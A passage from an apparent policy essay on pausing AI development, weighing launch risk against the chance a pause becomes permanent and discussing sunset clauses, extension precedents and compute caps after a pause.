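How much the danger of a permanent pause matters depends on the launch risk. In the basic case, the risk today is 50 percent, and waiting 15 years raises a living person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch from 50 to 77 percent. The wait is worthwhile unless it has more than about a one-in-three chance of becoming permanent. But if the risk today is 10 percent and a year's pause would lower it to 9, even a 0.4 percent chance of permanence would cancel the benefit. (These new calculations treat a permanent pause as a total loss, which slightly overstates the harm, since people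 would still live out ordinary lives.) People who think AI is fairly safe can therefore reasonably worry much more about a permanent ban than people who expect disaster.

### Making resumption the default

Lawmakers can put the burden on those who want to continue a pause. Under a sunset clause, the pause lapses on a set date unless the legislature votes to extend it. Amodei's proposed waiting period would similarly end unless an agency extended it. A law could also limit the length of each extension, or require the government to publish an estimate of how much risk the extension would remove.

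But extensions can become routine. Since late 2015, a clause in annual American spending laws has blocked clinical trials of heritable changes to human embryos. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done year after year.

A sunset clause could also end a pause too early. If the legislature deadlocked, the pause would expire even if the launch risk were still 40 percent and falling fast, whereas an open-ended ban would stay in force. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by replacing an expired pause with a speed limit rather than no rules. In the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, one critic of the essay agreed that stopping temporarily and then removing all limits would make a sudden jump more likely, but denied that anyone was proposing this.

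A speed limit would also deal with some of the overhang. In Gan's model, companies normally use half their computing power for capability research. After a one-year pause, capping that share at one eighth would hold them to their original pace. If computing power kept doubling every six months, the cap after a five-year pause would have to be about 0.05 percent. Even then, it would not offset the better methods researchers had found during the pause.
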